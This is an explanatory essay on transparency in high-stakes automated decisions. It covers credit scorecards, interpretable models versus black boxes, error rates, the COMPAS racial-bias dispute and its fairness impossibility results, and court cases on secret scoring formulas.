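# Transparency in high-stakes automated decisions and the case for interpretable models over black boxes

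## What a black box is and what people mean by transparency

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer model makes, or that relies heavily on the model's output. Banks use such models to decide who gets credit, and employers use them to choose whom to interview. In many US courts, judges see a computed risk score before they decide whether to release someone from jail. The people affected often cannot find out what the model took into account, and sometimes the official who acts on the output cannot either. Proposals to change this are usually described as calls for transparency, which has broad support on paper. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) cites a survey in which 73 of 84 prominent AI strategy documents mentioned transparency or explainability. That count overstates the agreement, because "transparency"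 covers several different requests, and a lender or a court can grant one while refusing the others.

### From facts to a score, and from a score to a decision

Most of these models predict a single event, such as a loan default or a new arrest. Developers build them from records of people whose outcomes are known. The records are usually tabular data, meaning rows and columns with meaningful fields, such as age or number of missed payments.

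Credit scoring is the plainest example of the procedure. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes the steps in *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter written for its examiners in 2007. The developer gathers a sample of past accounts and applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applications that the lender turned down. The developer then uses statistical analysis to select, from what may be hundreds of characteristics, the few that best separate good accounts from bad. Each possible answer on each of these characteristics is worth a number of points, which add up to the applicant's score. Before launch, someone who did not build the model tests whether it ranks good and bad accounts in the right order, using accounts held back from the sample.

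The FDIC points out that most scores only rank people by risk. The lender turns the ranking into decisions by choosing a cut-off, below which it refuses credit. That choice is a business judgement, because a lower cut-off brings in more customers and more bad loans. Some lenders also set a band of scores within which a person reviews the application. Two lenders can therefore treat the same score differently. FICO (2026), whose scores 90% of the top US lenders use, gives the example of one lender that offers its lowest interest rates to people with scores above 730 and another that requires 760.

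About 35% of a FICO score depends on payment history, 30% on amounts owed, 15% on the length of the credit history, and the rest on the mix of credit types and recent applications. A hypothetical lender uses a much cruder scorecard with only the three heaviest categories. An applicant can earn up to 250 points for payment history, 200 for debt use (how much of the available credit she has drawn), and 150 for length of credit history. The pass mark is 420. One applicant earns 170, 110 and 120 points, for a total of 400, so the lender refuses her.

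This scorecard is an additive model, which means its output is a sum of separate contributions, one for each input or small group of inputs. The applicant would get 110 points for her debt use whatever her payment history. Anyone who has the table of points and her file can check the result by hand and see that she fell 20 points short.

### Two kinds of black box

A black box is a model whose working people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, insists on distinguishing these two causes. If the imaginary lender keeps its table of points secret, for example, the model becomes a black box to every applicant, even though a schoolchild could do the arithmetic. COMPAS, a commercial risk score widely used in US courts, seems to be a black box because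 of secrecy, since Rudin reads its documentation as describing a model that people could follow if the owner released it.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that FICO trained its credit-scoring models with logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs, and that the company gave interpretability as a reason for the choice. Yet the details of the scoring remain mostly confidential. According to the FDIC, vendors sometimes withhold key formulas even from the banks that buy their models, and supply an outside party's validation reports instead.

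A model can also be hard to understand because it is complex. A deep neural network passes the facts about an applicant through many layers of calculation, and each layer mixes the results of the one before. The effect of a missed payment therefore depends on everything else in the applicant's file. Even if the owner published every number in the network, readers and the owner's own engineers would struggle to say why it rejected a particular applicant.

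Complexity and secrecy call for different remedies. In an appendix, Rudin observes that outsiders at least know which variables a complicated but open model uses and can examine its parts, whereas they may not be able to run even one test case on a simple but secret model. Some models are both complicated and secret. Vendors who want to keep a model secret have a reason to make it complicated, because outsiders can reconstruct a short formula from its outputs. A few hundred applicants who compared their files and scores could probably work out the imaginary lender's table. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) presents Rudin's distinction alongside an older one by Burrell, which adds technical illiteracy as a source of opacity, since publishing code does not help people who cannot read it.

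### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model is restricted in form so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. The usual examples for tabular data are short scorecards, short lists of if-then rules and small decision trees. Rudin gives no general definition, reasoning that what people can follow varies by field, and describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to only lightly constrained ones.

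A model's form alone does not guarantee that people can understand it. Under Lipton's strictest test, a model is transparent if a person could take its inputs and parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A scorecard only adds numbers, so one with three lines passes, but 3,000 lines are too many to work through. Lipton argues that a compact neural network could be easier to understand than the longer scorecard. A looser test requires each part of the model to have an intuitive meaning on its own, but those meanings can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, so a reader can follow the sum correctly and still draw a wrong conclusion about vaccines.

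A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Often it is a second, simpler model built to imitate the black box. It can also be a statement of what would have changed the outcome, as in Rudin's example of an applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt.

Any such account is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model actually computes. Rudin points out that an explanation can reproduce a black box's predictions almost perfectly while relying on completely different inputs. Suppose an analyst who has never seen the imaginary lender's scorecard notices that most refused applicants live in a handful of postcodes, and writes a rule that predicts the lender's answer from the postcode. The rule might agree with the lender nine times in ten, but it is a false account of the scorecard, which doesn't include postcodes.

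In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish two sources of error. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the world, and descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, is how well an interpretation captures the model. A perfectly faithful account of a bad model can be very useful, since it may reveal that the model is bad. The listener's understanding of the account is a separate matter. *GFGE* (2026) defines it separately and adds that even an interpretable model's result still needs to be communicated to the person concerned.

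### Counting a model's mistakes

A person can understand a model completely and still not know how often it is wrong. Finding out requires comparing its predictions with what happened. Suppose the imaginary lender runs its scorecard on 1,000 borrowers whose loans have ended and treats every score below 420 as a prediction of default. It can't include applicants it refused because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

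| | Below 420 (flagged) | 420 or above (low risk) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 100 | 700 | 800 |
| Defaulted | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses the same two-by-two layout for predictions of reoffending, and three measures can be calculated from it. The false positive rate is the share flagged among people who did not do the predicted thing, here 100 of the 800 borrowers who repaid, or 12.5%. The false negative rate is the share rated low risk among people who did it, here 50 of the 200 defaulters, or 25%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who did it, here 150 of 250, or 60%.

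Depending on the denominator, the same 100 people are one in eight of the reliable borrowers or four in ten of those the scorecard flagged. An applicant who knows she would repay will care about the one in eight, while a loan officer looking at a flagged file will care about the four in ten. Much of the argument over COMPAS has been between people using different denominators.

All three measures depend on the cut-off. If the lender raised it to 450, it would miss fewer defaulters but refuse more people who would have paid. Google's *Classification*, a lesson on testing such models, explains that whether to raise or lower the cut-off depends on which mistake does more harm.

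AUC measures how well a model ranks people, without using a cut-off. It is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where a positive case is a person who did the predicted thing. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose two borrowers who defaulted had scores of 380 and 430, and three who repaid had scores of 400, 470 and 510. There are six ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer. The defaulter correctly has the lower score in five of these pairs, but not in the sixth (430 against 400), so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Researchers like AUC because it lets them compare two models with a single number. However, it does not measure whether the lender's cut-off is sensible, and Lipton warns that neither accuracy nor AUC offers much assurance against racial discrimination.

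### Four demands under one name

People expect many benefits from transparency. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists accountability, better decisions, the exposure of bias and the chance for people to challenge errors. No single disclosure provides all of these. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) finds that regulations differ in what they require to be explained (the data, the algorithm or the outcome) and in whether the explanation concerns one individual or the whole system. In practice, people who call for transparency want one or more of four things.

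The most modest form of transparency is notice that a model played a part in the decision. The refused applicant would learn that a scorecard was used, but not why she failed. Without notice, she might not know there was anything to ask about. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) counts such notices as a transparency practice and treats explainability separately.

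A second demand is for the reasons behind an individual decision. The lender might tell the applicant that she lost 90 points for debt use, 80 for payment history and 30 for the length of her file. US credit law already requires lenders to give specific reasons in an adverse action notice when they refuse someone, and European law contains rights to an explanation. But people can be persuaded by a reason that tells them nothing. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, recalls a 1970s experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. They succeeded in 60% of attempts when they gave no reason, 93% when they gave the empty reason that they needed to make copies, and 94% when they gave a real excuse. A company could soothe its customers in the same way, so Weller asks who benefits from an explanation as well as who hears it. Even an accurate reason can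 fall short. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Edwards and Veale to argue that an explanation is not meaningful if the person cannot use it to contest or correct the decision.

Access to the model itself provides more transparency. With the table of points, the applicant could redo the sum and find that a wrongly recorded late payment had lost her the 20 points she needed. A journalist could run thousands of invented applicants through the model. O'Shaughnessy gives the example of an Idaho law that requires openness about both the models and the data behind the risk scores that courts use before trial. Requiring both matters because, as Weller notes, the algorithm or the data alone may not be very informative.

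The remaining demand is for published test results. These come from an audit, which measures a system's results, such as its error rates by group, and need not examine the inside of the model. The public would learn from an audit of the imaginary scorecard that it turns away one reliable borrower in eight. The refused applicant still would not know whether she is one of them, even if she also had the table of points, because the points can be added correctly and the prediction can still be wrong.

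### Five positions

Disagreement over how to run high-stakes automated decisions has produced five main positions, and a person can hold more than one of them.

- Owners should be free to keep their models proprietary, because secrecy rewards the investment and makes the scores harder to game.
- Whoever makes an automated decision owes the person affected the reasons for it, whatever kind of model produced it.
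- High-stakes decisions should use only interpretable models, a view whose best-known advocate, Rudin, has proposed barring a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well.
- Accurate black boxes are acceptable if a separate method explains their outputs after the fact, as *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) argues for medicine.
- Tested results should settle whether a system is fit for use, much as safety tests do for the aircraft autopilots that Weller mentions, even if nobody fully understands its inner workings.

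## The COMPAS investigation and the dispute over racial bias

*Machine Bias*, published by the American investigative newsroom ProPublica in May 2016, made COMPAS a public issue. The reporters tested the score without seeing its formula, by collecting thousands of scores and checking whom the police arrested afterwards. They concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, answered that the same data showed no bias, and three criminal justice researchers agreed. The two sides disagreed about which error rate matters, and researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both sides' standards when two groups have different arrest rates.

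COMPAS scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. Some concern the defendant's past, but others ask whether a parent ever went to jail, how many friends take illegal drugs, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. None asks about race. The software produces a score from 1 to 10 and labels 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Shortly before publication, Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of the formula, naming education and employment as factors, but withheld the calculations as proprietary.

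Broward County in Florida adopted the scores in 2008, when the sheriff's office wanted to relieve its crowded jail without building another. Judges received the scores at pretrial release hearings. Their influence there is unclear, because the judge who oversaw most of the hearings told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. The effect was easier to see in a Wisconsin case. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and the prosecution and defence had agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw a high score for future violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. He later cut the sentence to 18 months, which he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

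### How ProPublica ran the test

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward because it is a large county that used the tool before trial, in a state with strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people assessed at the pretrial stage and used names and dates of birth to match them with criminal records up to 1 April 2016. They found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

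They then defined recidivism, or reoffending, as a new arrest within two years, the period that Northpointe's own guide gives for the score. They didn't count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. After removing people with less than two years of information, they had 7,214 defendants for their tables of errors.

Such tables also need a cut-off. ProPublica treated a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest, and a low score as a prediction of none. It chose this cut-off because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

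| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had received a medium or high score, a false positive rate of 45%. The rate for white defendants was 23%. Among defendants who had a new arrest, 48% of the white defendants had received low scores, compared with 28% of the Black defendants. So COMPAS overrated the risk of Black defendants more often than that of white defendants, and underrated it less often.

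The racial gap in positive predictive value is much smaller. Of the defendants COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. ProPublica reported that COMPAS correctly predicts recidivism 61% of the time, but that figure is the combined positive predictive value. Across all 7,214 predictions, COMPAS was correct 65% of the time.

ProPublica used a logistic regression to test whether longer criminal records explained the gap in false positives. Black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history, charge level and later recidivism. Chouldechova ran a similar check on non-recidivists alone. In this group, the odds of a medium or high score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences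 and charge. Differences in record and age account for part of the gap, but a large part remains.

The public probably remembers the individual cases better than the regressions. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanours, took a child's bicycle and scooter and received a risk score of 8. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, shoplifted some tools and received a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, while Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for a warehouse break-in. A few such pairs cannot establish how common the mistakes are, so the case for bias depends on the statistical tables.

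### The replies from Northpointe and the criminologists

Northpointe, which later became equivant, downloaded the data and published its own analysis. According to equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the reporters had chosen statistics that ignored the different base rates of recidivism. The base rate is the share of each group with a new arrest, which was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in ProPublica's file. The company preferred predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value to be the same for each group. It also argued that the scales were equally accurate for both races. ProPublica's figures gave this claim some support, since the score ranked pairs of defendants correctly 62.5% of the time among white people and 62.3% among Black people.

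In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica denied ignoring the base rates and pointed to a statistical test that had accounted for them. It also quoted the view that a score could be unbiased from the judge's perspective and biased from the defendant's. The judge and the defendant use different denominators, like the loan officer and the applicant in the scorecard example.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp wrote the longest independent defence of COMPAS, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, though they did not endorse the tool or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They feared that a faulty study would discredit risk assessment just as both political parties were ready to reduce imprisonment. They also feared it would send officials back to unaided judgement, which decades of research had found less accurate.

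Flores and colleagues took their definition of bias from educational and psychological testing, where a test is biased if the same score means different things for different groups. They applied it to 5,278 Black and white defendants. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white ones. They then predicted arrest from the COMPAS score, age and sex, and checked whether adding race improved the prediction. It made no significant difference, so an official who knew a defendant's score would have learned almost nothing more from the defendant's race. Rearrest rates within each band were also close:

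| COMPAS band | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

This is good evidence that a score meant roughly the same thing for both groups. The criticisms of ProPublica's method are of mixed quality, but one is right. ProPublica used a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, in a sample of more than 10,000 people, to infer that the score worked differently by race. But the table of errors does not depend on that inference.

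Flores and colleagues also objected that pretrial defendants were the wrong population to study, because Northpointe had designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole. But they acknowledged that Broward County was using those scales on pretrial defendants. A study of the tool in use had to follow the county's practice, so the objection applies at least as much to the county as to the reporters.

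They argued that ProPublica should not have grouped medium scores with high ones, but their own recount weakens that argument. When they counted only high scores as predictions of arrest, the false positive rates fell sharply, to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the groups rose from about two to one to almost three to one. ProPublica had run the same check in its original analysis and found rates of 16% and 5%.

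### A mistake in the dataset

The data that all these people were using contained a serious error, which nobody publicly identified for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. The records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 should have been in a two-year study. ProPublica had correctly removed those with no new arrest but kept those who had one.

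If a defendant was assessed in October 2014, about 18 months before the records ended, the file kept them as a recidivist if police arrested them again in 2015 but left them out if they were not rearrested. Barenstein counted 998 recidivists who should not have been in the file. Removing them lowers the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the results by race as follows.

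| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

ProPublica's main finding holds after the correction. The false positive rate depends only on people with no new arrest, and the correction removes none of them. The false negative rate could have changed, but it barely did because the 998 extra recidivists had nearly the same mix of scores as the other recidivists.

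The correction lowers the positive predictive values, because fewer of the flagged defendants are recidivists. In the corrected data, 48% of all flagged defendants had no new arrest within two years, compared with 39% in the original file. Northpointe's predictive parity also becomes more approximate, as the gap between the groups grows from four percentage points to six. Flagged white defendants were less likely than flagged Black defendants to have a new arrest, so the score was somewhat harsh on white defendants by Northpointe's chosen measure. Northpointe and Flores and colleagues had both reused ProPublica's files without noticing the problem, so some of their figures were wrong too.

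Even a corrected file would record arrests rather than offences. Chouldechova points out that courts care whether someone commits another crime, but the data record only whether the authorities caught them. In the FBI figures she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police are more likely to catch offenders from one group, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups while overstating that group's offending relative to the other's. Flores and colleagues list the reliance on arrests among the limits of their own study. It weakens both their finding of no bias and ProPublica's error rates, since some people whom both sides counted as non-recidivists will have committed unsolved crimes.

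### Why the error rates had to differ

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reported that four groups of scholars, working separately, had all concluded that a score could not be equally predictive for both races without producing more false alarms for one of them, as long as Black defendants had a higher rearrest rate.

Chouldechova's version needs only the definitions of the three measures. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p are recidivists. The score flags all the recidivists except those it misses, which makes (1 − FNR) × pN people correctly flagged, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, then for every person correctly flagged there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly flagged. With a PPV of 60%, for example, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 right ones. Multiplying the two expressions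 gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N non-recidivists gives the false positive rate, FPR:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

The original ProPublica tables fit the formula, as they must:

- For Black defendants, 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 = 0.448, or 45%.
- For white defendants, 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 = 0.235, or 23% before rounding the factors.

The first factor is the group's odds of recidivism, which a score's developer cannot change. If COMPAS had had the same PPV (59%) and false negative rate (48%) for Black defendants as for white ones, the Black false positive rate would have been 1.059 × 0.691 × 0.523, or about 38%. That is still 15 percentage points above the white rate, compared with an actual gap of 21 points. With Barenstein's corrected counts, the same substitution gives about 41%, so correcting the data error would not make the rates equal.

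The remaining six or seven points in the original data arose because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black recidivists than of white ones, which raised the false positive rate for Black defendants. Its slightly higher positive predictive value for Black defendants offset part of that increase.

A gap in false positive rates alone is therefore poor evidence that a developer built prejudice into a score. If base rates differ between groups, any score with predictive parity will have unequal false positive or false negative rates, unless it makes no false positives at all. But this is not a reason to prefer predictive parity. The same math implies that a score with equal error rates would have unequal predictive values, and someone could call that score biased just as confidently.

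Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about probability scores with no cut-off. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, means that in each group, about 30% of the people given a score of 30%, for example, are recidivists. The second is that recidivists have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that non-recidivists do too. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

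Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. That score is also a weighted average of x, the average score among recidivists, and y, the average among non-recidivists, so p = px + (1 − p)y. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must therefore be equal. The rearrangement fails only when x is 1, which forces y to be 0. Prediction is then perfect, with every recidivist scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0.

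Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that relaxing the conditions slightly does not help much, because a score that approximately meets all three must still come close to one of the two special cases. They did not recommend giving up any particular condition, but they explained why calibration matters to a decision-maker. If a 30% score meant a higher risk for one race than for the other, a judge would have an incentive to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race.

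Chouldechova calculated the effects of choosing between predictive parity and equal error rates in Broward County. Keeping the PPV at the white level while lowering the Black false positive rate to match the white one would mean missing about 70% of Black recidivists, up from 28%. She preferred, at least in some cases, to give up predictive parity, which a court could do by setting a different cut-off for each race. ProPublica reported that when she tried a change of this kind on the Broward data, the scores were wrong equally often about both groups. The share of correct predictions stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. With different cut-offs, a Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score could receive different labels, and Chouldechova acknowledged that equal outcomes would require treating people differently.

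How much unequal error rates matter depends on what a high score leads to. Chouldechova analysed a simple rule under which low scorers receive the minimum penalty and high scorers the maximum. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between the groups' average penalties equals the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If the penalty ranged from nothing to 12 months in jail, the 21-point gap ProPublica found would mean that Black defendants who would not reoffend spent about two and a half months longer in jail, on average, than their white counterparts. The same error rates would have very different effects if high scores led to offers of drug treatment or help with housing.

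### What the study changed, and what it had to do with secrecy

Later research treated racial bias in risk scores as a general statistical problem rather than a question about one company. In an early account in The Washington Post (2016), some of the researchers argued that the disagreement was mainly about an ethical question of fairness. ProPublica had published its data, which Barenstein (2019) described as perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. The data is also used in teaching. In CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars*, students apply the competing definitions of fairness to the data and decide which one a just system should require.

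The dispute had less effect on practice. Wisconsin's Supreme Court cited the controversy in 2016 but still allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017) alerted defence lawyers to new research that could support a racial bias challenge. Broward County officials told ProPublica that they had not changed how they used the scores after either the investigation or the academic papers.

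The investigation's central finding concerns error rates, and the reporters reached it without the formula, although people often cite the case as an argument against black boxes. They audited the scores by matching them to records of what happened afterwards. Publishing the formula would not have closed the gap in error rates between groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem for any method of assigning scores, including human judgement. A lender that published a one-page scorecard would face the same conflict if two groups of its borrowers defaulted at different rates.

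ProPublica complained that neither defendants nor the public could see what might be causing the disparity. Tim Brennan, a founder of Northpointe, said it was hard to build a score without items that can be correlated with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and that accuracy fell without them. Because the formula was secret, outsiders could not check how much each item improved accuracy or widened the gap, although other researchers later tried to reconstruct the formula from the scores.

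Individual scores were also hard to check. James Rivelli, arrested in Broward for shoplifting, scored 3 despite a record that included aggravated assault, multiple thefts and felony drug trafficking. He told ProPublica he was surprised, and guessed that the county had not counted his five years in a Massachusetts prison. Records from other states were supposed to count. If they had seen the calculations, he or a prosecutor could have worked out whether someone had left out part of his record or the formula gave it little weight.

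The lack of published tests was a separate and more basic obstacle to judging racial bias. A 2013 review of 19 risk tools, cited by ProPublica, found that most had undergone only one or two validation studies in the United States, frequently by the people who had developed them. A co-author of the review could find no substantial body of US research on whether the scores were racially biased. By 2010, New York had extended COMPAS to probation departments across the state, except in New York City. The state published a comprehensive evaluation in 2012 that covered more than 16,000 people on probation but did not examine differences by race.

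## The case for proprietary models and the objections to secret scores

Private companies develop nearly all the software that US police, courts and prisons use, and many of them, like Northpointe, treat its workings as trade secrets. They have some good reasons for this. People who have been scored by secret formulas object that no one should lose their liberty or job because of a score nobody can check.

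### Why vendors keep models secret

The main argument for proprietary models is that companies invest in ideas only if rivals cannot copy the results for free. Rudin, Wang and Coker oppose secret scores in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020), but they grant that COMPAS resulted from years of painstaking sociological research and that protecting such an investment seems reasonable. Patents are expensive and do not always cover software. A trade secret lasts as long as the owner can keep it, but the law does not stop rivals from working out the formula by honest means, so disclosure could end the protection.

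In *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), the lawyer Rebecca Wexler sets out this reasoning to argue against it, and describes a case in which a judge accepted it. Michael Robinson, charged with two murders in Pennsylvania, asked to see the source code of TrueAllele, a program that had matched his DNA to a bandanna found near the scene. The developer said disclosure would let competitors put him out of business. The judge refused Robinson's request, partly because the developer might otherwise decline to testify and leave the prosecution without its expert. Robinson went to trial without the code, and the jury acquitted him.

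Vendors also warn that people will game a score once they know how it works. Wexler accepts that some methods need secrecy, since tax cheats would escape if they could predict audits. For COMPAS, the argument is strongest for questions that rely on the defendant's own account of friends, work or attitudes, and weak for age and past arrests, which nobody can change by studying a formula. Even on the attitude questions, most defendants could guess without knowing the exact weights that they should not defend stealing.

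Finally, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, replying for Northpointe in 2020, wrote that every agency using the company's tools "already has full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes". On this view, the public body responsible for the decision can check the model, which is a black box only to outsiders. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote this reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) and object that "the agency" does not include the person being scored.

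The claim that disclosure would ruin vendors looks doubtful, because some of their competitors disclosed and stayed in business. STRmix, TrueAllele's main rival, claimed 54% of the US market in 2017 while letting defendants examine its source code under a protective order, a court order that punishes misuse of the information. Its developer said the business depended more on training and support than on the code. HunchLab, which competed with the crime-forecasting company PredPol, used only open-source code and revealed all its input variables.

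Wexler argues in the law review article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that trade secret law exists to stop competitors, and a defendant is not a competitor. Civil courts routinely share commercial secrets under protective orders, and she wants criminal courts to do the same. This would also answer most of the gaming argument, because the formula would go to a defence expert and not to every future defendant. Courts have often refused. Wexler describes one California case in *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (The New York Times, 2017). The court withheld TrueAllele's code from Billy Ray Johnson even though his lawyer had offered to sign a protective order, and Johnson was sentenced to life without parole. When a federal judge did order New York City to hand over the code of its own DNA program, expert witnesses promptly found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors.

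### The Loomis ruling

Eric Loomis brought the best-known challenge to the secrecy of COMPAS. Wisconsin prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

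Loomis argued that due process entitled him to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the scores without knowing how COMPAS weighed its inputs. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) rejected this argument in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, writing for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Loomis had received the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how many times he had been arrested before (12). He could have corrected any wrong answer or argued that other evidence showed the scores were wrong.

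Because the workings of COMPAS were secret, neither Loomis nor the state could prove how it used gender. Loomis said that it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared men with other men. Bradley held that using gender was acceptable because it made predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender.

Under the ruling, judges may use a COMPAS score to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it cannot be the deciding factor on supervision. They must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Any presentence report that contains a score must list these limits and warn the judge that:

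- the vendor has withheld how COMPAS weighs its factors and calculates its scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, no study has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
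- Northpointe designed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

The permitted and forbidden uses are hard to separate, because a finding that someone is unsafe to supervise in the community usually leads to prison. Loomis's judge had cited the scores when he ruled out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because the judge later said he would have imposed the same one without them.

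The warnings also give the judge little to act on. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, pointed out that a judge may discount the score but understands its calculation no better than the defence does. Suppose a defendant has just joined a drug treatment programme. A judge who cannot see how many points COMPAS gives for age or past crimes has no way to weigh the programme against those factors. According to the law blog Written Description (2017), the US Supreme Court asked the federal government for its views on the case and then declined to hear it.

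### Glenn Rodríguez and the Houston teachers

Bradley's reasoning assumed that a person who can see the answers can get a mistake corrected, but Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake in his answers and could not get it corrected. He had gone to prison in New York for taking part at 16 in an armed robbery that left a man dead. Twenty-six years later, he had gone a decade without a disciplinary infraction, but in July 2016 the parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct.

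Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked yes on question 19 of the form, which asks whether the prisoner appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". By comparing forms with other prisoners, Rodríguez found a man whose answers matched his except on that question. When staff reassessed another prisoner and changed the same answer from yes to no, that man's score fell from 8 to 1. Washington Monthly reports that the coordinator who had completed Rodríguez's form agreed in writing to change the answer, but nobody produced a new score. Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the old score. He eventually won parole and left prison that May.

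Rudin and colleagues conclude that defendants need to see the scoring mechanism as well as the inputs. The weights would have let Rodríguez prove how much the error mattered. But staff could have fixed the problem by rerunning the software with the right answer, without publishing anything. He needed a right to prompt correction at least as much as he needed the formula.

A federal court in Texas considered both failings in 2017. Houston's school district had paid the software company SAS to score teachers by their students' progress on standardised tests. SAS subtracted the statewide average growth from the average growth of a teacher's students, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. The district rated teachers who scored −2 or below as ineffective and set out to remove most of them. Education Week (2017) reported that the teachers' union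 had sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, who argued that the secret calculation denied them due process.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers vs. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas applied an established rule that a public school teacher facing dismissal must be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error in them. The vendor, SAS, had withheld its algorithms from the district as well as the teachers, so not every vendor gives the agency "full access". The district did not check the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. The teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code, could not either. Even when someone found a mistake in a score, the district would not correct it promptly.

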